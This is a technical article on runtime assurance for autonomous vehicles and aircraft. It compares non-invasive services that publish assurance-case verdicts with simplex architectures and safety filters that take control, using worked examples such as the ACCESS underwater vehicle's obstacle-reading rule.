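# Runtime assurance services that advise an autonomous system without taking control of it

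## What a non-invasive runtime assurance service is

A runtime assurance service is software that checks whether the safety argument for a robot, vehicle or aircraft still holds while the machine is operating. A non-invasive service only publishes the result. The machine's own software reads it and decides whether to carry on, slow down, change plan or stop. Many authors reserve the term "runtime assurance" for mechanisms that can also override the machine. Here it means any check during operation that a system stays safe, whether or not the service can intervene.

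Such a service combines two older practices. Software engineers attach monitors to running programs to catch errors, and safety engineers write structured arguments that a regulator reviews before a hazardous system goes into use. The service uses a monitor to keep checking the argument after the regulator's review.

### Layers and monitors

An autonomous system usually has four layers. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of obstacles with their distances and speeds. The decision logic uses that description to choose goals, modes and configurations, including where to go next, how cautiously to proceed and when to give up on a task. The controller turns the chosen goal or path into commands, and the actuators (motors, thrusters, brakes) carry them out.

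Actual designs are less tidy. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents an engineering method for safety-critical systems and applies it to an autonomous underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. The vehicle's operator, either a person or a navigation system, requests a speed, a heading or a mode. A component called the Last Response Engine keeps a register of nearby obstacles and sends a speed and heading to the autopilot, which drives the actuators. Depending on its mode, the engine passes the operator's inputs through, runs the vehicle autonomously at full speed, slows it near an obstacle or steers it away from a likely collision. In the terms used here, the Last Response Engine belongs to the decision logic and the autopilot is the controller.

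Wei and colleagues write that the engine "advises" the autopilot, but this advice amounts to a command because the autopilot takes instructions from no other source. They also say the engine provides run-time safety assurance, in the sense that includes taking control. The non-invasive service is separate software, and its advice is weaker because the recipient has other inputs and can disregard it.

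A monitor reads data from a running system and judges whether a stated property holds. In *A Taxonomy for Classifying Runtime Verification Tools*, Falcone, Krstić and colleagues give the example of a hybrid car engine whose electric power must not stay below a threshold for longer than a set period. The monitor receives observations of the power signal and produces a verdict of true, false or inconclusive. A verdict can be inconclusive because the monitor sees only the part of the run that has already happened. For example, if a program must eventually close every file it opens, the monitor cannot reach a true or false verdict while a file is open and the program is still running.

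### Assurance cases

A runtime assurance service checks properties that come from an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers often call it a "safety case" when safety is the only concern. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) names three elements: claims that identify the harms to consider and the acceptable degree of risk; evidence consisting of analyses, reviews and tests; and an argument that connects the evidence to the claims.

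Safety cases began in Britain after inquiries into petrochemical disasters. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) report in *Safety Cases* that new British systems in sectors such as defence, nuclear and rail need a safety case before approval. The alternative is certification against a standard, which prescribes the development process and the tests but leaves the claims and the argument largely implicit. Rushby illustrates this with a demanding test-coverage criterion for flight software. It is not immediately clear whether meeting the criterion supports a claim that the testing was adequate, that the requirements were good or that the software has no unintended function. This is a problem for checking safety at runtime, because a monitor needs a stated claim to check.

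Assurance cases can be very long. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, mention a preliminary one, for surveillance on airport surfaces, that runs to 200 pages. Much of industry writes them as free text. The most widely used graphical alternative is Goal Structuring Notation, for which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) provides a reference definition. A fragment of the underwater vehicle's case, in simplified wording, shows the main elements:

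| Element | Role | In the underwater vehicle's case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim about safety | On sensing a close static obstacle, the Last Response Engine switches to high caution mode and cuts speed to 0.1 m/s |
| Assumption | A statement the argument takes as true | The operator is not in control |
| Strategy | The way a goal breaks down into smaller goals | Model the engine's behaviour formally and argue over its parts |
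| Context | Information the argument refers to | The state-machine model of the engine |
| Solution | A pointer to evidence | A machine-checked proof that the model cannot deadlock |

The strategy yields three smaller goals: the engine enters high caution mode when there is a risk of collision, it then sends the command to slow down, and it never deadlocks. Each goal has its own solution, and the proof in the table supports only the goal about deadlock. The top goal also depends on claims about the sensors and the autopilot, which must be argued in other parts of the case.

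### Why a case can become false in operation

The deadlock proof concerns a mathematical model, so nothing that happens in the water can refute it, but events there can undermine the rest of the argument. For example, if a sensor fails, the claim that the vehicle slows down near obstacles is no longer supported, even if the Last Response Engine works as designed.

Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, lists what a safety argument typically depends on. The list includes a particular design, configuration and environment, a set of hazards and the claim that the set is sufficient, estimates of the risk from each hazard, and claims that the chosen mitigations work. All of these can change after approval, and often do. Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the primary source of failure in certified software, and gave the problem a logical form. Part of an assurance case can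 be a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The theorem states that the system S satisfies the requirement R under the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. It remains true over time, but while any of those assumptions is false, it gives no reason to believe that S satisfies R.

This happened to a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. The unit that supplied the autopilot with air and motion data restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, but its restart algorithm assumed that at most one was. The autopilot then responded to what Rushby describes as essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions.

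A false assumption does not always mean danger, because the current situation may not depend on it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point about systems with machine-learned components. When operational data drift away from the data used in development, the system may still operate safely, but the drift may invalidate the calibration behind a runtime threshold. An "invalid" verdict therefore means that the justification for safety no longer holds, but it does not establish whether an accident is near.

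In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) record a traditional objection to updating an assurance case from operational data. The objection, which belongs to the static view of assurance, is that if operation forces a change in the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with. This seems right where the engineers overlooked an assumption. It is less persuasive where the case stated its assumptions and conditions later departed from them, since a conditional argument can still be correct after it stops applying.

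### From runtime certification to dynamic safety cases

Once the assumptions are explicit, software can check some of them during operation. Rushby proposed this in 2008 as a supplement to assurance before deployment, and gave it the deliberately provocative name "runtime certification". Methods already existed for automatically generating monitors from formally specified properties. His main new idea was to take those properties from the assurance case.

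Not every assumption can be monitored this way. In the Boeing incident, a monitor would have had to recognise the faulty accelerometers, and fault tolerance is hard because such faults cannot always be recognised. Rushby therefore added monitors for anomalies, meaning departures from the behaviour engineers observed in testing, and monitors for system-level safety requirements.

An Airbus A340 incident shows why it is useful to monitor system-level properties. In February 2005, two of the aircraft's engines flamed out over Europe with plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel. The one in charge gave correct commands but could no longer put them on the data bus, so the pumps never received them. The backup systems stayed idle because the computers did not both register as failed. A check of the low-level requirements would have found nothing wrong, since the requirements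 themselves were at fault. A check on a system-level property, such as "the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour", could have caught the problem. Without the one-hour limit, the property would require only that the pumps activate eventually, and no monitor could ever establish that they had failed to do so.

Rushby left open what should follow a violation. The options ranged from logging it and waiting for clearer signs of trouble to starting a repair at once, so runtime certification covers both services that report and mechanisms that intervene. In one cautionary example of automatic intervention, from May 1997, the display system of an Airbus A300 registered a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, treated it as implausible and reset itself. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover the aircraft. This supports the conclusion that detecting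 an anomaly and choosing the response are separate problems, and that the choice needs information from the whole system. It does not prove that advice is safer than intervention, because software that automatically obeyed bad advice would also have blanked the displays.

The next step came from Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, who proposed safety cases that engineers keep current throughout a system's life, with an example from aviation. Habli explains the idea as a cycle of four activities:

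1. Identify the sources of doubt in the case and tie each to something measurable.
2. Monitor those quantities.
3. Analyse the data and update the confidence in the claims that depend on them.
4. Respond by changing the system, the case or both.

Rules determine how the software responds to the data. In one example, if air traffic density exceeds the level the case assumed, the software removes the branch of the argument that depended on it. In another, if confidence in a claim drops below a threshold, an engineer receives an urgent task to inspect the evidence. These rules change the argument or assign work to the people who maintain it, without steering an aircraft.

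*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes software that completes its own assurance case during operation. Its example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that reconfigures itself. The designers leave part of the argument blank, and the software fills it in after selecting a new configuration and generating evidence that the configuration meets the requirements. The completed case therefore justifies an adaptation that the software has already chosen. A non-invasive service uses the case earlier, making its validity an input to the choice. In December 2025, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues found in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications of dynamic safety cases were still scarce.

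### The pattern in *ACCESS*

Wei and colleagues describe this kind of service in the last of their method's seven steps. Software automatically evaluates the assurance case during operation and reports to the system whether the case is valid, but it "shall not take control of the system in any form". The system can use the result to determine its own safety status and return to a safe state, which is one it can remain in, such as a complete halt.

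They return to the point when they evaluate the method, describing a non-invasive service as one that "does not interact directly with the decision-making components" of the target system. This still allows the service to advise the decision logic, because the same sentence has the target system consult the results and adapt, and the decision logic is the part that adapts. The service sends the decision logic no commands, sets none of its parameters and changes none of its modes. Instead, the decision logic reads the verdict at points set by its own program.

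A service without authority over a vehicle can still influence it. If a designer programs the decision logic to halt on every invalid verdict, a false alarm will stop the vehicle just as a stop command would. But the rule that connects the verdict to the halt belongs to the decision logic, where its designers can qualify the rule, delay the halt or weigh the verdict against other information. Wei and colleagues assume in their evaluation that a system would consult the service and adapt, but their experiments do not test this.

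### Three meanings of "non-invasive"

Work on monitoring uses "non-invasive" in at least three ways, and a design can satisfy one of them while failing another.

"Non-invasive" sometimes means that nobody has inserted probes into the monitored code. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) explains that delays from software probes can disturb the timing and synchronisation of concurrent programs and so change what they do. This is called the probe effect. Hardware monitors avoid it, while software monitors normally intrude to some degree. Falcone and colleagues consider a strictly non-invasive framework impossible in general and treat interference as a spectrum.

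"Non-invasive" can also mean that the monitored component stays unmodified, which matters if it comes from a supplier or has already passed certification. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019), in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, describe ways of observing a program from outside. Engineers can wrap the library functions that the program calls, or collect events from the virtual machine or operating system that runs it. These techniques are hard to move between platforms, and they reveal only library calls or a predefined set of events. An unmodified component can still contain instrumentation if it was delivered with detailed logging, and a monitor can read those logs without any change to the component.

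"Non-invasive" here means that the monitor has no authority over the system's behaviour. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) separates three roles for a monitor. In runtime verification, it observes the system and flags violations. In runtime adaptation, it takes corrective action itself, possibly after a violation, and in runtime enforcement it intervenes before one occurs. A non-invasive service performs only runtime verification, and the monitored system carries out the adaptation that follows. In a simplex architecture, by contrast, a trusted module transfers control from an unverified controller to a verified one.

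The design in *ACCESS* gives the service no authority over the vehicle, but it does not clearly meet the other two criteria. The vehicle's software has to call an interface to hand over its sensor readings, which is a form of instrumentation, and developers have to write the decision logic to consult the service's verdict. A team that buys a closed decision-making component could use this design only by changing that component or building something around it.

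### From data to verdict to adaptation

During operation, for example, the underwater vehicle copies its obstacle sensor readings into a data model that the service can inspect. One claim in the assurance case is that these readings lie within a specified range, and its evidence is a rule that the service runs against the latest data. If a sensor develops a fault and its readings leave the range, the rule fails, the claim loses its support, and the part of the case that relied on trustworthy sensors becomes invalid. The service then publishes that verdict.

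The vehicle's behaviour has not changed yet. The decision logic queries the service, receives the verdict that the case is invalid and selects a response. Wei and colleagues suggest a complete halt. The decision logic passes the new goal to the controller, which commands the actuators as it would for any other goal. If the designers wrote no rule for an invalid verdict, or if the decision logic never queries the service, the vehicle keeps using a sensor that the service has already identified as faulty.

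## Simplex and other architectures that take control

In the last example, the underwater vehicle kept using a faulty sensor because its decision logic was not required to act on the verdict. In a simplex architecture, the trusted module can hand control to the verified controller without relying on the decision logic.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces the formal version of Simplex to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on safely upgrading control systems while they run. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, a co-author of both that paper and the 1998 one, and cites Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The design is still used. An aviation standard, ASTM F3269, builds on it, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*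 makes it the runtime layer for vehicles and robots whose software includes large general-purpose AI models.

### Parts and control cycle

The advanced controller controls the system in normal conditions. It may be a neural network, complex optimisation software or a human pilot. The baseline controller usually performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. A decision module chooses between the two controllers, and a switch carries out the choice. Authors also call the advanced controller "primary" or "complex", and the baseline controller "backup", "safe" or "reversionary".

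One control cycle runs as follows:

1. Sensors and estimation software supply the current state, such as position and speed.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module works out whether the baseline controller could still keep the system safe after that command.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command to the actuators. If not, the switch passes the baseline controller's command instead.

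The third step looks beyond the next state because physical systems have inertia, and a module that checked only whether the next state was safe might act too late (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*).

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, put this into mathematical form. The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system. The advanced controller's proposal is the desired input, u_des, and the actuators receive the actual input, u_act. A runtime assurance mechanism is a mapping:

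(x, u_des) → u_act

Its first objective is to keep the system within its safety constraints, and its second is to keep u_act as close to u_des as the first allows.

A non-invasive service falls outside this definition because it only publishes a verdict and never alters an input. Hobbs and colleagues call the ability to alter unsafe control inputs the "critical feature" of runtime assurance. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a study by Slagel, White and colleagues from NASA's Langley Research Center, likewise defines runtime assurance in terms of a monitor that acts when it detects a violation. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what engineers can prove. A proof about where a vehicle will go has to cover the commands that reach its actuators, which a verdict alone does not determine.

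### Constraint set and safe set

The constraint set contains every state in which the system has not yet broken a safety limit. If each limit i has a function φᵢ that is negative when the system breaks it, the constraint set is:

C_A = { x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i }

A system in this set can still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a wall. The car is d metres from the wall, approaches it at v metres per second, and can brake or accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The constraint is d ≥ 0. A car 2 metres away at 3 m/s satisfies it but needs v²/2 = 4.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever any controller does.

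The safe set, C_S, excludes such states. It is a part of the constraint set that is forward invariant, which means that a system that starts there stays there:

x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

The car's largest safe set contains the states in which the stopping distance is no longer than the remaining distance, or v² ≤ 2d. The car may travel at up to 4 m/s with 8 metres remaining and up to 2 m/s with 2 metres remaining. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller as well as the vehicle, so a baseline controller that brakes at half strength would have a smaller safe set.

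The car's safe set follows from one line of algebra, but safe sets for most real systems are much harder to compute. The methods generally do not scale to systems with many state variables, and they may yield sets far smaller than the largest possible one. A smaller set is still safe, but it makes the baseline controller take over more often than necessary.

### The switching condition

Let F be a model that predicts the next state from the current state and a command, and let u_b(x) be the baseline controller's command. The rule is:

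- u_act = u_des, if F(x, u_des) ∈ C_S
- u_act = u_b(x), otherwise

Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3.9 m/s, and the advanced controller commands full acceleration. After a tenth of a second, the car would be 7.605 metres away at 4.0 m/s. Then v² would be 16 and 2d only 15.21, so the decision module rejects the command and the baseline controller brakes.

The safety proof is an induction over time steps. Suppose the system is in C_S. The decision module accepts the advanced controller's command only if it keeps the next state in C_S. If the module rejects the command, the baseline controller acts, and the next state is still in C_S because C_S is forward invariant under that controller. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

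If C_S can't be computed in advance, the decision module can test individual states by simulation. It simulates the baseline controller for a fixed number of steps from the predicted next state, and accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a small set of states known to be safe. These might be standing still for a car, or flying a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft. This method works better in changing surroundings than a precomputed C_S, since only the simulation's parameters need updating. However, the effect of errors in the model and sensor data grows with the length of the simulated path.

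Designers must also decide when the advanced controller gets control back. An unlatched design returns it as soon as the switching condition clears. This can make the system flip rapidly between controllers, which wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched design waits for a separate release condition, such as the end of a manoeuvre or a person's approval.

### Safety filters

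A safety filter changes the advanced controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues describe a family of these under the name active set invariance filtering. At each step the filter solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the available inputs u, subject to aᵢ(x)u + bᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i

Satisfying the constraints must keep the system in C_S, and every state in C_S must have an available input that satisfies them.

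For the car, let h = 2d − v², which is zero at the edge of the safe set. One suitable constraint limits how fast h may shrink: dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive number that the designer picks. While the car is moving towards the wall, this works out as:

u ≤ −1 + αh/(2v)

With α = 0.5, a car at 2 m/s may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² when it is 8 metres from the wall. At 4 metres it must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 2 metres it must brake fully. A simplex switch would allow full acceleration at both 8 and 4 metres and then brake as hard as possible near the edge of the safe set. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, but it needs more computation and a model whose derivatives it can use.

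Mehmood and colleagues object that the system would be unsafe if the optimisation problem had no solution at some step, or if a solver performed badly on it. For the car, a solution exists everywhere in the safe set, because full braking always satisfies the constraint there. For a more complicated system, engineers would have to prove that a solution always exists.

Hobbs and colleagues call these filters "minimally invasive", a term easily confused with "non-invasive". A filter makes small changes, but every command passes through it, and it can change any of them.

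### NASA Langley's proof of the general pattern

Slagel and colleagues proved the simplex pattern in PVS, a theorem prover that checks each step of a proof by machine. They model the system as a hybrid program, which combines software steps with continuous motion:

((?M ; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M ; β))*

Here α is the advanced controller, β is the baseline controller and M is the condition under which the advanced controller may run. The program tests M, runs α if M holds and β if it does not, and repeats this any number of times. The function m accounts for the monitor sampling the system at intervals of up to τ seconds, which means α can run for that long after M becomes false.

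To prove that a safety property S always holds, an engineer picks a handover condition G, which describes the states that the baseline controller can deal with, and proves three statements:

- At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
- From any safe state, every monitored run of the advanced controller preserves S and ends with M or G true.
- From any state where G holds, the baseline controller preserves S for as long as it runs.

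The general theorem then implies that the whole system is safe. Another version, which lets the advanced controller regain control, requires one more condition on when the baseline controller may stop.

The team applied the theorem to three drone scenarios, and the proofs produced design limits. In one scenario, a drone follows another and must keep a minimum distance. The team could prove that it does so only after requiring the sampling interval to be no longer than the follower takes to brake from its top speed to its lowest speed. In another, a fixed-wing aircraft flies freely inside a circle, and a baseline controller turns it back when it enters a surrounding ring. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can cover between samples plus twice its largest turning radius. For an aircraft flying at 20 m/s with samples every half second and a turning radius of 50 metres,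 the ring must be at least 110 metres wide.

The advanced controller is mostly a black box in these proofs, but all three scenarios limit the speeds involved. Slagel and colleagues also leave aside the difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

### What the guarantee assumes

Like Rushby's theorem about assumptions, a simplex proof remains valid when an assumption fails, but it no longer applies to the actual vehicle. The proof assumes that the vehicle starts in a safe state and that the following conditions hold.

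The decision module uses a model to predict the vehicle's motion, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee doesn't hold if the model differs significantly from the vehicle. Engineers can include disturbances in the model and prove safety for all of them, but this shrinks the safe set, so the baseline controller takes over sooner.

**Trustworthy state estimates.** The decision module assumes that x is correct. Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails. If one does, a mechanism that can take control can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a ground-avoidance system could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if a navigation unit failed. The underwater vehicle's sensor fault would also undermine a simplex architecture that relied on the same sensor, unless a separate monitor detected the fault.

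The baseline controller, which serves as the fallback, must be verified to stay in C_S, because the induction fails if it can leave. The actuators must also work, since a correct braking command has no effect if the brakes have failed.

The decision module must detect the danger, and the baseline controller must take over, before the system leaves the safe set.

Later designs each relax some requirement of the original architecture, usually by strengthening another.

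### Dropping the proof of the baseline controller

Verifying a baseline controller in advance is hard. Where the system's motion and limits are linear, engineers can derive both the controller and the decision module by solving a matrix inequality. Mehmood and colleagues note that no such direct method exists for nonlinear systems. Their Black-Box Simplex architecture therefore accepts a baseline controller that nobody has verified, and checks its plans during operation:

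1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller extends it into a sequence that should end somewhere safe, such as at a standstill.
3. The decision module checks the sequence against a model. If the sequence is permanently safe, the module stores it in place of the old one.
4. The actuators receive the next command from the stored sequence.

"Permanently safe" means that the system stays within its limits throughout the sequence, and indefinitely afterwards if it keeps repeating the last command. If the baseline controller produces a bad plan, or the check takes too long, the system follows the last plan that passed. The safety theorem requires only a correct decision module and a safe plan at the start. This result is weak by itself, because a module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy it. The team therefore also proved that the advanced controller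 keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the other two components are optimal.

A test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16s that started on a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The baseline controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

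The safety argument now depends on the model and the computer that runs it. The team's laptop simulated a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in a two-second decision period. A real fleet would probably need faster or parallel hardware to avoid often falling back on stored plans.

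### Systems with many controllers

A modern autonomous vehicle has separate controllers for the mission, navigation and steering. A single decision module for all of them would be hard to verify. Independent modules for each controller would be easier to verify, but could miss hazards that arise between components.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, give each component a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees. Their example is a ground rover that must never run out of power. When its battery runs low, the mission planner's baseline controller sends it back to the last power station. This is safe only if the rover can get there, so the navigation component guarantees that the return trip will use no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving the station. Only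 navigation's baseline controller can meet that guarantee, so navigation must switch to it when the mission planner switches to its own baseline controller. The team calls this coordinated switching.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework in which a compiler generates the decision modules. Each module can also return control to the advanced controller, under a rule the team proved safe. A module runs every Δ seconds. While the advanced controller is in charge, the module computes every state that any controller could reach within 2Δ and switches to the baseline controller if any of them is unsafe. It looks two periods ahead so that the baseline controller will run at least once before the system can leave the safe set. It returns control when the system reaches a smaller set of states from which no controller could make it unsafe within 2Δ.

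This protection makes the system somewhat slower. A simulated drone flying a route between four points took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, but could collide with obstacles. It took 14 seconds with the protected system and 24 with the baseline controller alone.

In a longer test of 104 simulated flight hours, baseline controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and advanced controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the baseline controller soon enough. The proof was correct, but it relied on a timing assumption that the test computer did not meet. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. This seems plausible,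 but they had not yet tried it.

### Letting the trusted layer use machine learning

Simplex designs normally keep the output of unverified components away from the trusted ones. Bansal and colleagues relax this rule for self-driving cars. They start from Perception Simplex, an earlier design that checks a machine-learned driving system with a simple laser-based obstacle detector, which has a proven range for obstacles of a given height. If the driving system misses an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. The safety layer cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops the car for harmless ones.

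Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the driving system. The safety layer can use the driving system's lane detection, so that it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the throttle for those in the next lane. When the driving system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first sends back the violated constraints and requests a new proposal. The driving system can then adapt, as it would with a non-invasive service, but the safety layer takes over if the new proposal also fails.

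The team tested lane information in the CARLA driving simulator, with parked obstacles and no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the driving system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs per scenario. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected system always collided, and both protected designs always stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane nobody collided, and the designs differed in how often they finished the route:

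| Design | Routes finished | Average time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The CARLA driving system could not accept constraints, so the team tested the request for a new proposal in another simulator, nuPlan. The car finished 29 of 39 runs there. The team has not tested both links together.

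The safety argument depends on lane detection being independent of obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues define the two as independent if a fault in one cannot reach the other, which still allows both to depend on a shared earlier stage. In the experiment, both functions were part of the same end-to-end driving model, so a single fault might plausibly upset both. The guarantee does not cover that case. According to the team's analysis, Synergistic Simplex is then riskier than Perception Simplex, though no riskier than the driving system alone. The proof also assumes that obstacles do not move towards the car, which excludes most city driving.

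### Protecting the mission as well as the vehicle

Tsai and Hariri extend the check to commands that are safe for the vehicle but would prevent it from completing its task. Their monitor predicts the effects of a high-level driving command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision, enter a restricted area, miss a required checkpoint or run short of fuel for the rest of the route. A fallback controller then takes over.

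They injected faulty commands into a highway simulator and ran each method 108 times, with three checkpoint layouts and varying traffic:

| Method | Share of missions completed | Detection rate for mission faults | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 0.44 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Check of the current mission state | 0.44 | 0.41 | 30.3 |
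| Prediction of vehicle safety and mission | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.4 |

The simplex result is little evidence about the architecture, because the version tested had no mission constraints to check. Phan and colleagues had already applied simplex to a mission property, that a rover visits all its targets within a set time. The check of the current mission state detected many faults and triggered the fallback often, but the system completed no more missions than it did without protection, because the check usually reacted after the mission was in trouble. With the predictive monitor, the system completed 52% of missions when the monitor looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead, with almost no gain beyond that. At four steps, the monitor also rejected 8% of acceptable commands in runs without faults.

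Tsai and Hariri then examined 30 runs in which their method failed. In all 30, the fallback activated but could not rescue the mission, and in 24 the vehicle also became unsafe. The fallback keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down, but they do not prove that this is safe from every state in which the fallback might take over, so the simplex guarantee does not apply. They recommend stronger recovery control and the ability to replan the mission.

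## How the service reads the system and evaluates its assurance case

A simplex decision module compares a predicted state with a safe set, whereas a non-invasive service has to connect live data to an argument, so that a bad sensor reading counts against the claims that depend on it. Two research projects have built software for this. In *ACCESS*, the service evaluates the assurance case itself. In NASA's Troupe project, monitors on a rover check requirements that come from an assurance case, and people on the ground watch the results.

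### How *ACCESS* makes a case dynamic

Wei and colleagues store the assurance case as structured data in a tool called the Assurance Case Management Environment (ACME). Each piece of evidence has an entry that records the location and type of its file. The entry can also hold a validation rule, a short program that reads the file and returns true or false. When an engineer evaluates the case, ACME runs the rules and marks the evidence that fails.

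During development, the rules check design documents. One of them reads a spreadsheet of failure rates for the power supply of the vehicle's proximity sensor and computes the single-point fault metric:

SPFM = 1 − (rate of dangerous faults that no safety mechanism catches) / (total failure rate of the safety-related parts)

In the published fragment, the safety-related parts have a total failure rate of 129 failures per billion hours, of which 8.5 are dangerous and uncaught. The metric is therefore 93.4%, which is above the 90% target, so the rule returns true. If a designer later chose a less reliable component, the next evaluation could flag the evidence.

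Runtime evaluation applies the same mechanism to live data, which is a strength of the design. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), work on adapting safety cases at runtime generally lacks strong links to the results of design-time verification, whereas ACME keeps design-time and runtime evidence in one case.

Engineers first have to decide which parts of the case should depend on live data. Wei and colleagues leave this to the engineers' judgement. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy proposed a more systematic method, which *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises. Engineers look for challenges that could arise during operation, link each one to the claim it questions, and monitor for evidence that the challenge is real.

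In the underwater vehicle's assurance case, the claim about slowing down near obstacles depends on a claim about the sensors, which two smaller claims support. The first is that the sensors are reliable enough, which is based on the failure-rate analysis. The second is that the obstacle data lie within a specified range, which the service can check only with live data.

The vehicle's software supplies those data by passing six numbers about an obstacle to a Runtime Data Driver, a small Java class that the team generated from its data model. The driver writes the numbers into the model. Every 50 milliseconds, a program called the Dynamic Safety Management System runs the validation rules against the model's current contents.

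A failed rule can invalidate much of the case. The case has five modules, covering the platform, the operator, the autopilot, the Last Response Engine and the vehicle as a whole. The platform module contains the sensor claims. The engine's module depends on the platform and autopilot modules, and the whole-vehicle module depends on the other four. One out-of-range sensor value therefore invalidates the platform, engine and whole-vehicle modules, but the operator and autopilot modules stay valid. If the service reported only that the whole case was invalid, the decision logic could not locate the problem. It could choose a better response if the service also published the branch that failed.

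### The obstacle-reading rule

The rule has six range checks, all of which must pass. The published code gives the limits without units, but they make sense as metres and metres per second. The table applies the rule to three invented readings. In the third, the obstacle is 3 metres to the north, but a faulty sensor reports 30 metres.

| Quantity | Allowed range | Normal reading | Out-of-range reading | Plausible but wrong reading |
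|---|---|---|---|---|
| North–south distance | −50 to 50 m | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| East–west distance | −50 to 50 m | −5 | −65 | 0 |
| Obstacle depth | −10 to 0 m | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| North–south velocity | −5 to 5 m/s | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| East–west velocity | −5 to 5 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical velocity | −5 to 5 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The rule rejects the out-of-range reading based on a single value, so it cannot distinguish a broken sensor from a working one in unexpected surroundings, such as a pond with an obstacle 12 metres down. "Invalid" is a reasonable verdict either way, since the assurance case assumed a working sensor and a shallower obstacle, but the two situations might need different responses.

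### What a range check misses

The plausible but wrong reading is more dangerous. The Last Response Engine requires the nearest moving obstacle to be more than 7.5 metres away before it switches from operator control to its main autonomous mode. At the true distance of 3 metres, it should not switch. With a reading of 30 metres, it would switch if the other conditions were met, while the service reported that the sensor evidence was valid.

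The rule also accepts old data because it never checks the time stamp. Before deployment, the model contains a default reading in which every distance and velocity is zero and the time stamp is −1. Those zeros are all within range, so the service would accept the sensor evidence before the sensor had reported anything. If the sensor or the driver stopped working during a dive, the last good reading would stay in the model and keep passing. The rule also checks only the first obstacle reading in the model, so it would ignore a second sensor.

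Missing data are easy to detect. *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems* (Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino) describes software that keeps a countdown for each input and restarts it whenever a message arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the message is late. The software marks the input as unreliable only after a set number of failures in a row, so one lost message does not change the result.

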